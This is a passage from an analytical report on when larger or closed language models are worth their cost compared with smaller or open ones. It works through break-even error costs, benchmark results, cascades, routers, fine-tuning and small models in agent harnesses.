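The gaps in accuracy are at most four texts in 500, which could easily be chance. A wrong label on a film or product review rarely costs 74 cents, so the smaller model is better value.

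Fine-tuning an even smaller model can be better still. The fine-tuned Qwen3 8B that beat the zero-shot models on news topics generates no text and takes 42 milliseconds per story, compared with about 13 seconds for the zero-shot 27B model. It would label a million stories in under 12 hours, which costs about $32 on an H100 rented at $2.74 an hour, compared with about $1,600 for the zero-shot 27B model.

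The saving has to cover the cost of the labelled examples. At 10 cents each, 10,000 labels cost $1,000. The fine-tuned model therefore becomes cheaper after about 630,000 stories, not counting the cost of the training run. It would also make about 43,000 fewer mistakes per million stories.

Naive Bayes did as well as the 27B model on news topics and is even cheaper, classifying a million texts in about two minutes on an ordinary processor. On the Amazon reviews, it was 9.6 points behind, so the 27B model is worth its price only if a mislabelled review costs more than 0.16 / 0.096, or about 1.7 cents.

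### Expert questions without search

Size is worth more when a model has to answer from stored facts. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical tests, the larger open models led the smaller ones by 10.9 points on average when the questions had no answer options. A question that takes 200 tokens to read and 1,000 to answer would cost 0.31 cents at Qwen3.8 27B's prices. If the larger model costs five times as much, it adds 1.24 cents per question and is worth using when an error costs more than about 11 cents. One minute of a pharmacist's time at $60 an hour costs $1. Five times is a cautious assumption, since the listed price of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model, is only 3.3 times that of the 27B model.

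This average does not apply to every pair of models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did no better than its V4 Flash on the version with answer options, so a buyer choosing between those two should test them on the actual questions first.

Erol and colleagues found a similar pattern in models from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives the average cost of a correct answer for four open models, with the human expert as the fallback. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

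| Model | Two-digit addition | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.00005 | $18.58 | $15.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $0.00016 | $18.58 | $10.67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $0.00069 | $10.43 | $8.67 |
| DeepSeek R1 (671B, reasoning) | $0.0018 | $14.57 | $3.41 |

Nearly all the cost in the last two columns is the expert's fee, so a model that solves more problems saves far more in fees than it adds in token costs. On science questions, the 405B model cost about $8 less per question than either smaller Llama model. On addition, where every model was accurate, the 405B model cost 14 times as much as the 8B model.

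The researchers also calculated how much each type of model lowered the best achievable cost, compared with doing without it. Large models that do not reason at length, a group that included two closed ones, lowered it by 33% on GPQA-Diamond and by 45% on BBQ, a test of reliance on stereotypes. On the maths tests they lowered it by 0.1% at most, because cheap models or reasoning models could do the same work for less money. This fits the evidence that stored knowledge depends on size more than reasoning ability does.

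A higher price does not guarantee more knowledge. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. The open model GLM-5.1 scored 0.325 at a total cost of $3.73, and the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372 at $20.68. GPT-5.5 cost the most, $38.60, and did no better than Sonnet.

With scores this low, a clinician has to check every decision. Suppose each check costs $5 and, as a simplification, that the score is the share of usable decisions. Checking would cost $15.38 per usable decision with GLM-5.1 and $13.44 with Sonnet. Sonnet is worth its higher price if running it costs less than $1.94 more per usable decision.

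### Long agent tasks

On agent tasks, a larger model can be both cheaper and more accurate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outscored the smaller Qwen3.8 27B on Artificial Analysis' main index at about a sixth of the cost per task, so at hosted prices it is the better choice however much an error costs.

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 open models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5, on 30 tasks with simulated tools such as record searches. The table shows five of the models, with the open ones priced at cloud rates of $0.50 to $2.50 an hour. The last column compares each model with the one above it.

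| Model | Tasks passed | Cost per run | Break-even error cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 3B | 40.0% | 0.018 cents | |
| Ministral 3 8B | 55.2% | 0.16 cents | 0.9 cents |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.9% | 0.67 cents | 11 cents |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 2.0 cents | none (no gain) |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.1% | 3.0 cents | none (less accurate) |

Moving from 3 to 8 billion parameters is worth the extra cost even when a failure costs very little. Moving from the 8B model to Gemma 4 26B becomes worthwhile once a failure costs 11 cents, although the larger model's accuracy is less than five points higher.

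The averages don't show how much results differed between short and long tasks. Gemma 4 26B passed every task that needed no tools and 96% of those that needed one tool call. It passed none of the longest tasks, which required the model to respect a set of constraints over 8 to 12 tool calls. GPT-5 passed 10% of these and Ministral 3 8B passed 16%, a difference that could be due to chance.

A model that never succeeds has an infinite cost per success. The evaluation group METR (2026) similarly notes that the spending a model needs to reach a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score. A model that rarely succeeds is not much more useful. If a person has to check each run for $1, a success costs about $10 with GPT-5, which succeeds 10% of the time, and $6 with Ministral, which succeeds 16% of the time. Doing the job by hand may be cheaper.

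Closed models newer than GPT-5 (2025) have a clear lead over open models on some hard tasks. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) tests how well agents can program open language models through their weights. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0 on the benchmark's index, and the best open model, Qwen3.8 27B, scored 7.5. Sol produced a perfect result in 26 of 168 cases, and no open model did so in more than two. Even if a run with Sol cost $10 more, each additional perfect result would cost about $70, which is less than many engineers charge for an hour.

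Other agent work found the opposite. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), models write rules for detecting cyberattacks. Given enough turns, the open model GLM-5.3-flash matched the strongest closed models for less than a tenth of their cost. Under the benchmark's published limit of 70 messages, the leading open and closed models were too close to separate. That limit cut off 12 of the 50 runs by DeepSeek V4 Flash, while a limit of 250 messages cut off none. A tight limit on steps can therefore make a slower, cheaper model look less able than it is.

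The chance of succeeding once is the wrong accuracy to use in the rule when a job recurs. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of construction-finance work, reports how often a model completes a job correctly once and how often it does so five times in a row. It warns that ranking models by the first measure would put them in the wrong order for a finance department. The researchers ran 40 tasks five times each, at 0.4 to 1.5 cents per run with open models. At the list price of Claude Opus 4.8, the same tokens would cost about 28 cents per run. If Opus were 10 points more accurate, it would be worth the extra cost when an error costs more than about $2.75, and a wrong payment to a contractor can easily cost more than that.

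### What larger models are worth to the people using them

In the jobs above, an answer is either right or wrong, but many people use models as assistants and correct the output themselves. For them, a larger model's extra accuracy mostly saves time.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) describes a randomised experiment with 300 professional translators. Each worked with one of 13 language models or with none, on texts that took about ten minutes to translate unaided. For each tenfold increase in the training compute of the model they used, translators worked 12.3% faster, and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Their earnings per minute, including bonuses for quality, rose by 16.1%.

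These gains are worth far more than the tokens cost. Translators with a model took 414 seconds per text on average, so a 12.3% saving is about 51 seconds, worth about $1 at their average earnings of $1.18 a minute. Translating a text of 1,500 tokens costs about half a cent at Qwen3.8 27B's prices. If a model ten times as expensive saved that much time, the saving would be worth about 20 times the extra cost.

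Translators who took longer than the median on a first text without help saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase in compute, while the faster half saved 4.9%. A larger model therefore benefits an expert less, but the benefit would still exceed the cost of the tokens.

Results for other professions were weaker. In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models or no model. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less time per task, but the result was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31), so the true effect could be zero. Release date had a clearer effect, with time per task falling about 8% for each later year of release.

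Expert graders in the experiment also marked finished work on analytical tasks out of seven. When the models worked alone, each tenfold increase in compute raised the grade by 0.51 points, and the best models scored above 6. The average grade for people working with the models stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they had. People improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

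If that result holds more widely, a larger model's better writing is worth paying for only when people leave it mostly unchanged. The participants had an incentive to do well, since a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. But they worked through a basic chat window on short tasks, and people who know a model well may be better at deciding when to trust it. The experiment also found no significant gains on tasks that required outside tools, but the models could not use those tools, so this is weak evidence about current agents.

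Both experiments measured training compute, which depends on both model size and the amount of training text. The models also came from different developers and years. The gain per tenfold increase in compute is therefore only a rough guide to the gain from a larger model in the same series.

Buyers' choices are consistent with the break-even rule. *State of AI* (2026) studied model use on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. Models that cost 10% less had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Customers used closed models mostly for high-value work and open models for cheap, high-volume work. This comparison can't separate the effect of price from that of quality, but buyers would behave this way if errors cost them a lot.

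### Open and closed models at each price

A buyer of hosted tokens can also choose a closed model. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) reports that on 31 October 2026 an open model was the best buy at only 3% of budgets, down from 41% at the end of June. The post also promotes the data and analysis software that Village sells.

The count works as follows:

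1. Village estimates a capability score for each model from public benchmark results, and a cost per task from what testers paid for hosted models.
2. It takes 201 budgets, from 1% to 300% of what GPT-5 costs per task at its high thinking setting. Each budget is larger than the last by the same percentage.
3. At each budget, it finds the most capable model that costs no more than that amount.
4. The result is the share of budgets at which that model is open.

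The highest budget in the range is 300 times the lowest, so a 41% share covers a tenfold range of prices and a 3% share covers prices that differ by only about 19%. The share swings widely because the best model at a budget gets full credit for that budget even if it is barely ahead. It was 7% in mid-2025, 52% that September after a cheap DeepSeek release, and 20% in September 2026. The share also depends on the range chosen. When Village widened the range to run from 0.3% of GPT-5's cost to ten times its cost, the October share was 16%, because very small open models win at the lowest budgets.

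Village attributes the latest fall mainly to two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives Luna's price as $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. Both prices are less than half of what DeepSeek charges for V4.1 Flash. The count leaves out the main reasons for choosing an open model anyway, such as keeping data on one's own machines or running a chip at full load.

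*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), the closest academic study, combines benchmark scores with archived token prices. On GPQA-Diamond in November 2025, open models provided much of the best value at low and moderate cost, while closed models mostly had the lowest error rates. Dense open models were the best value at low accuracy, and mixture-of-experts open models were the best value at higher accuracy. The study analyzes each benchmark separately and predates the releases that changed Village's count, so it can't be used to confirm or dispute the 3% figure.

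Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks capability without regard to price. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

These comparisons go out of date quickly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, although the newest models keep getting more expensive to run. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that on most agent and professional tests, the cheapest current models match the best models from a quarter earlier. In the worked example, if the large model's price fell fivefold and the small model's stayed the same, the break-even error cost would drop from 22.5 cents to 2.5 cents.

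## Combining small and large models

If a small model can handle most tasks, a system can use a large model only for the rest and cost far less to run than the large model alone. How much accuracy the system loses depends on how well it picks the tasks to pass on.

### Cascades and routers

In a cascade, the small model answers first:

1. The small model answers the task.
2. A scoring rule estimates how likely that answer is to be right. It may use the probabilities the model gave its own tokens, or a separate program trained on past answers.
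3. If the score is above a threshold, the system returns the small model's answer.
4. Otherwise the system escalates: it sends the task to the large model and returns that answer instead.

A router picks a model before any model answers, based only on the task. It predicts which model will do well enough and sends the task to that model. One simple kind finds the most similar past tasks and picks the model that did best on them.

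A router never pays for two answers to the same task. A cascade does so on every escalated task, but it can judge the small model's actual answer, which usually reveals more than the question alone. Leaving out the cost of scoring or routing, which is normally tiny, the average costs are:

cascade: small cost + escalation rate × large cost

router: (1 − share sent to large model) × small cost + share sent to large model × large cost

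In the earlier example, the small model costs 0.2 cents per task and the large one 2 cents. If a quarter of the tasks go to the large model, the average cost per task is 0.2 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.7 cents for the cascade and 0.65 cents for the router.

A cascade is cheaper than the large model alone only if its escalation rate is below 1 − small cost / large cost. That limit is 90% in the example, but it is much lower for two models of similar size. In *Signed Rescue Routing*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a cascade from Qwen3 4B, which took 12.8 milliseconds per question, and Qwen3 8B, which took 19.6, so the limit was 35%. When the cascade escalated half of the questions, it scored 69.4%, slightly above the 8B model's 68.9%, but by the formula it took about 15% longer than the 8B model alone.

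### Why the large model does worse on escalated tasks

The small model in the example gets 80% of tasks right and the large one 88%. If the cascade escalates the quarter of tasks on which the small model's confidence is lowest, and the small model gets only half of those right, then it gets 90% of the remaining tasks right.

The large model will probably get fewer than 88% of the escalated tasks right, because the small model was unsure about them partly because they are hard, and hard tasks are hard for the large model too. The table compares a case in which the large model gets 88% of the escalated tasks right with one in which it gets 64% right.

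| System | Cost per task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.2 cents | 80% |
| Cascade, large model right on 64% of escalated tasks | 0.7 cents | 83.5% |
| Cascade, large model right on 88% of escalated tasks | 0.7 cents | 89.5% |
| Large model alone | 2 cents | 88% |

In the optimistic case, the cascade is both cheaper and more accurate than the large model. In the other case, it falls between the small and large models in both cost and accuracy. By the break-even rule, it is then the best choice when an error costs between 14 and 29 cents, while the small model is better below that range and the large model above it.

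On multiple-choice questions about school subjects, everyday scenes and science, Qwen3 4B got 38.2% wrong, and Qwen3 8B answered only about a third of those correctly. On another 5.3% of all the questions, the 4B model was right and the 8B model was wrong. Even a scoring rule that detected every mistake by the 4B model and sent those questions to the 8B model would have raised accuracy only from 61.8% to 74.2%.

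Wang and colleagues trained their scoring rule to predict whether the large model would correct the small model's answer or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. At an escalation rate of 25%, the cascade scored 67.6%, compared with 66.1% for a rule that predicted only the small model's mistakes and 63.5% for random escalation. The gain is tentative because the paper's figures are not fully consistent. Perfect selection should reach 74.2% at any escalation rate above 12.4%, but the reported score at 25% is 71.1%.

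Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for how much a scoring rule improves on random escalation. For two models and answers that are either right or wrong, the gain in accuracy, averaged over all escalation rates, is:

gain = a₁ × (1 − a₁) × (D₁ − ½) − a₂ × (1 − a₂) × (D₂ − ½)

- a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the small and the large model.
- D₁ is the chance that the score ranks a task the small model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing gives ½ and a perfect score gives 1.
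- D₂ is the same chance for the large model's right and wrong answers, still using the small model's score.

With accuracies of 80% and 88% and D₁ = 0.75, the gain is 4 points if the score does not predict the large model's mistakes (D₂ = ½). If the score also reflects difficulty that both models share, so that D₂ = 0.7, the gain falls to 1.9 points. So a good scoring rule has to detect the mistakes that only the small model makes.

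A small model sometimes makes few mistakes that a large model would correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, an October 2026 guide to fast decision models, describes a test in which models judged answers against a rubric. On the most confident mistakes of Jev, a fast judging model, large language models gave the same wrong verdict about 96% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the verdicts would have matched about half the time.

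A system can also let the small model decide when to hand over. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), the confidence at which models escalated varied widely and did not track model size. Qwen3.5 9B and 397B differed by 25 percentage points. When models reasoned before deciding and the prompt stated the costs, their choices came close to optimal, though the tests covered only yes/no predictions.

### What cascades and routers have saved

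Cascades are older than language models. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, applied the idea to 12 commercial language models whose prices differed by up to a factor of 100 or more. Their program learned from labelled examples which three models to call, in what order and with what thresholds. To judge from a headline whether the gold price would move, one version asked the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J first, then a 7.5-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 last. These were the savings when the cascade matched the best single model:

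| Task | Best single model | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|
| Gold price from headlines | GPT-4 | 98.3% |
| Spotting sentences that overrule earlier court cases | GPT-4 | 73.3% |
| Questions about a passage | GPT-3 | 59.2% |

The conditions were unusually favourable because the price gaps were enormous and the first two tasks had only a few possible answers. It also helped that on about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model such as GPT-J was right. Chen and colleagues warn that the training examples must resemble the tasks the system will handle in use.

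Gains were smaller in later tests. Bouchard used eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades beat the best single model available for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points on average. Adding a third model usually didn't help, and never by more than 0.43 points. When Bouchard simulated a very accurate confidence score that reflected only each model's own mistakes, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks. The benefit disappeared once the simulated score also reflected difficulty shared across models. The averages cover budgets from the cost of the cheapest model to the cost of the most accurate one, so they don't show how much a cascade would save someone who needs the best model's accuracy.

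Routers should be tested against a strong baseline, because any router looks good next to a random choice. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers with the best single model and with an "oracle" that picks the cheapest model after checking which ones were right. GPT-5 was the best of the 13 leading models tested. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or 31.7% cheaper at the same accuracy. Several did no better than GPT-5, and FrugalGPT was among those that had trouble saving money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% below GPT-5, but the comparison is not exact because it chose from its own pool of models.

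Different routers also perform similarly. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 of them on five benchmarks, and the top five differed by 0.22 points on average. Simply copying the choice that worked on similar past tasks came within 0.4 points of the best router on every benchmark. But the best routers still scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

Lu and colleagues suggest that routers mostly learn which model is better overall and rarely learn which one will get a particular question right. Ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and further tuning together added only 1.24 points on average. The oracle's lead was not mainly luck, since about 93% of it remained when the researchers judged each model by the majority of ten tries on one benchmark. They propose showing the router the beginning of a model's answer, which would make it more like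 a cascade.

#### Paying for the router itself

To train a router, a developer usually runs every candidate model on a set of past tasks and grades the results. Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, calculate how many tasks it takes to recover that expense:

break-even volume = upfront cost / saving per task

In the worked example, running both models on 10,000 past tasks costs $220. Using the router instead of the large model saves 1.35 cents per task, so the router pays for itself after about 16,000 tasks, or later if grading costs money. Lai and colleagues found that routers need only some of this data. Their method used 33% to 41% of the available results, kept accuracy about the same and reached break-even 1.9 to 9.5 times sooner than the fastest conventional router.

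In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (4 December 2026), Nambiar tested models on a banking benchmark, adapting the instructions to each model's typical failures and, in one configuration, sending difficult situations to a larger model. The article reports success on held-out tasks at three budget settings. The developer's time can cost far more than the test runs.

The 7% figure leaves out developer time. If the frontier model cost 28 cents per run, the cheaper system would save 26 cents, so it would take about 15,000 runs to recover $4,000 of a developer's time. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A bank can check whether a transfer reached the right account, but checking whether a customer got good advice is much harder.

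### Fine-tuning a small model

With enough labelled examples, a developer can instead fine-tune a small model on the task. The labels may come from people or from a large model. The developer trains the model on most of the examples, tests it on the rest, and repeats the process when the task changes.

Classifiers trained on labels already did well on news topics in the tests by Sada and colleagues. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha describe a fine-tuned model with 2 billion effective parameters that screens content for breaches of Airbnb's pricing and payments policy. On 10,000 test examples, it matched the quality of frontier models at about 1% of the cost and responded in under 100 milliseconds. Gibson and Elmalaha explain that small models without this training often miss distinctions that matter to the company, and that longer instructions help only up to a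 point. The result covers one task and comes from the company that built the system.

Airbnb's volume makes the choice easy. At 2,000 checks a minute, the model handles 2.9 million a day, so even a costly set of labels adds very little to each check. At lower volumes, the cost of keeping the model up to date can decide the matter:

months to recover the cost = upfront cost / (tasks per month × saving per task − monthly retraining cost)

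Suppose the large model costs 2 cents per task and an equally accurate fine-tuned model costs 0.1 cents. The first 5,000 labels cost 20 cents each, or $1,000, and 1,500 new labels a month cost $300.

| Tasks per month | Saved on model use | Left after retraining | Time to recover $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $190 | −$110 | never |
| 20,000 | $380 | $80 | 12.5 months |
| 100,000 | $1,900 | $1,600 | under 3 weeks |

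The example leaves out computing and staff time, which would raise the break-even volume. If the task never changes, it needs no monthly labels, and even 10,000 tasks a month would recover the cost in just over five months.

Fine-tuning also slows down changes to a system. Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues note in *Inference-Time Distillation* that it takes days of training and ties the developer to a fixed design. They propose instead choosing worked examples for each prompt and using a cascade that relies on whether repeated answers agree. The examples and repeated answers add tokens to every task, so this method suits work that changes often or runs only briefly.

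#### The chess example

Rosenblat (2026), in *When Smaller Models Win*, an August article for O'Reilly, uses chess to argue for specialised AI. Large language models lose to Stockfish, a chess program that is tiny by comparison. Because language models are trained on general text, nearly all of their parameters go to abilities that are useless in chess, whereas Stockfish searches through possible moves with a method built for the game.

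Chess is a good example of using the right tool for a task, but it is weaker evidence about fine-tuning small language models. Stockfish is not a language model. Its search works because chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and few office tasks have either. Shen and colleagues also found that larger language models kept some advantage at chess.

### Small models in agents

An agent's work takes many steps, such as choosing a tool, filling in its inputs and reading the result. Most current agents use one large general model for all of them. In the NVIDIA position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue against this because most of the requests are fairly simple. They count models under 10 billion parameters as small and outline a procedure for moving an existing agent from large models to small ones.

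A survey from later that year, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), takes the same position. It argues that agents often lose more time to coordinating steps and waiting for tools than to a lack of broad knowledge. It recommends keeping large models for the hardest cases, such as reasoning over several linked facts, making judgements that affect safety, and combining very long documents.

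Using a small model for most steps of a task can save a lot of money. If each step costs 0.2 cents with a small model and 2 cents with a large one, a ten-step task costs 20 cents with the large model alone, but 3.8 cents if the small model handles nine of the steps.

But mistakes add up over a chain of steps. Suppose the small model gets 98% of steps right and the large one 99.5%, and that a single mistake spoils the task. The large model alone then finishes 95% of tasks, and the mixed system 83%. The large model costs five times as much, but it is the better choice once a failed task costs more than about $1.33. Small models are good enough for most steps only if they are nearly as accurate as the large model on those steps, or if the system catches mistakes before the next step.

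Test results support the argument on short tasks but are less clear on long ones. In *AgentFloor*, Gemma 4 26B, which is above the 10-billion-parameter limit but has only 4 billion active parameters, handled single tool calls well but failed all the longest tasks. GPT-5 also passed few of the longest tasks, so handing them to a larger model would not have led to many more passes.

The price argument has also weakened for hosted models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs about a sixth as much per agent task as the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B. Switching models during a run also adds to the cost, because the new model has to process the whole history at the full input price. At V4.1 Flash's prices, processing a 100,000-token history costs 3 cents, compared with 0.06 cents if the history is already in the model's cache. Developers can avoid most of this cost by giving the new model a self-contained task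 with a short brief.

#### Five agent harnesses on very small models

A harness is the software around a model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and determines when the work is finished. Wang and Huang (*Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, 2026) tested five harnesses in November 2026 on models with 0.75, 1.9, 3.7 and 4.7 billion parameters, all of which fit on an 8 GB graphics card. Each pairing of harness and model attempted 18 tasks that required saving files to disk, and a program checked only those files.

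Of the 357 usable runs, 127 left none of the required files, and 85 of those ended with no sign of failure. A cascade that escalated only after a visible error would have accepted all 85. The share of runs without any required files ranged from 6% with one harness, Mingbird, to 69% with another, so the harness strongly affected whether small models produced any.

Mingbird had the highest average score at every model size, but Wang and Huang built it for models in this size range and also designed the tasks. They registered four comparisons with a rival harness in advance. Two of these, at 0.75 and 4.7 billion parameters, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The feature they expected to matter most, a set of six checks before the harness accepts that the work is done, had no clear effect on the average score at any size. A simpler rule that blocks repeated tool calls mattered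 far more. Without it, the 0.75-billion-parameter model's score fell by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and eight of its 18 tasks ended with no file.

The experiment can't show whether small models are good enough to replace large ones, because no large model ran the full set of tasks. The largest model, which has 35.5 billion total parameters but only 3 billion active ones, has results for six tasks. The experiment does show that testing small models in software written for large ones can understate what the small models can do.

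The studies that Wang and Huang cite disagree on whether better software helps small models more than large ones. In a comparison of five models on general assistant tasks, the most capable model gained the most from better software at the harder difficulty level. In a comparison of ten models, the more capable ones gained less when repairing reported bugs but more on open-ended programming.
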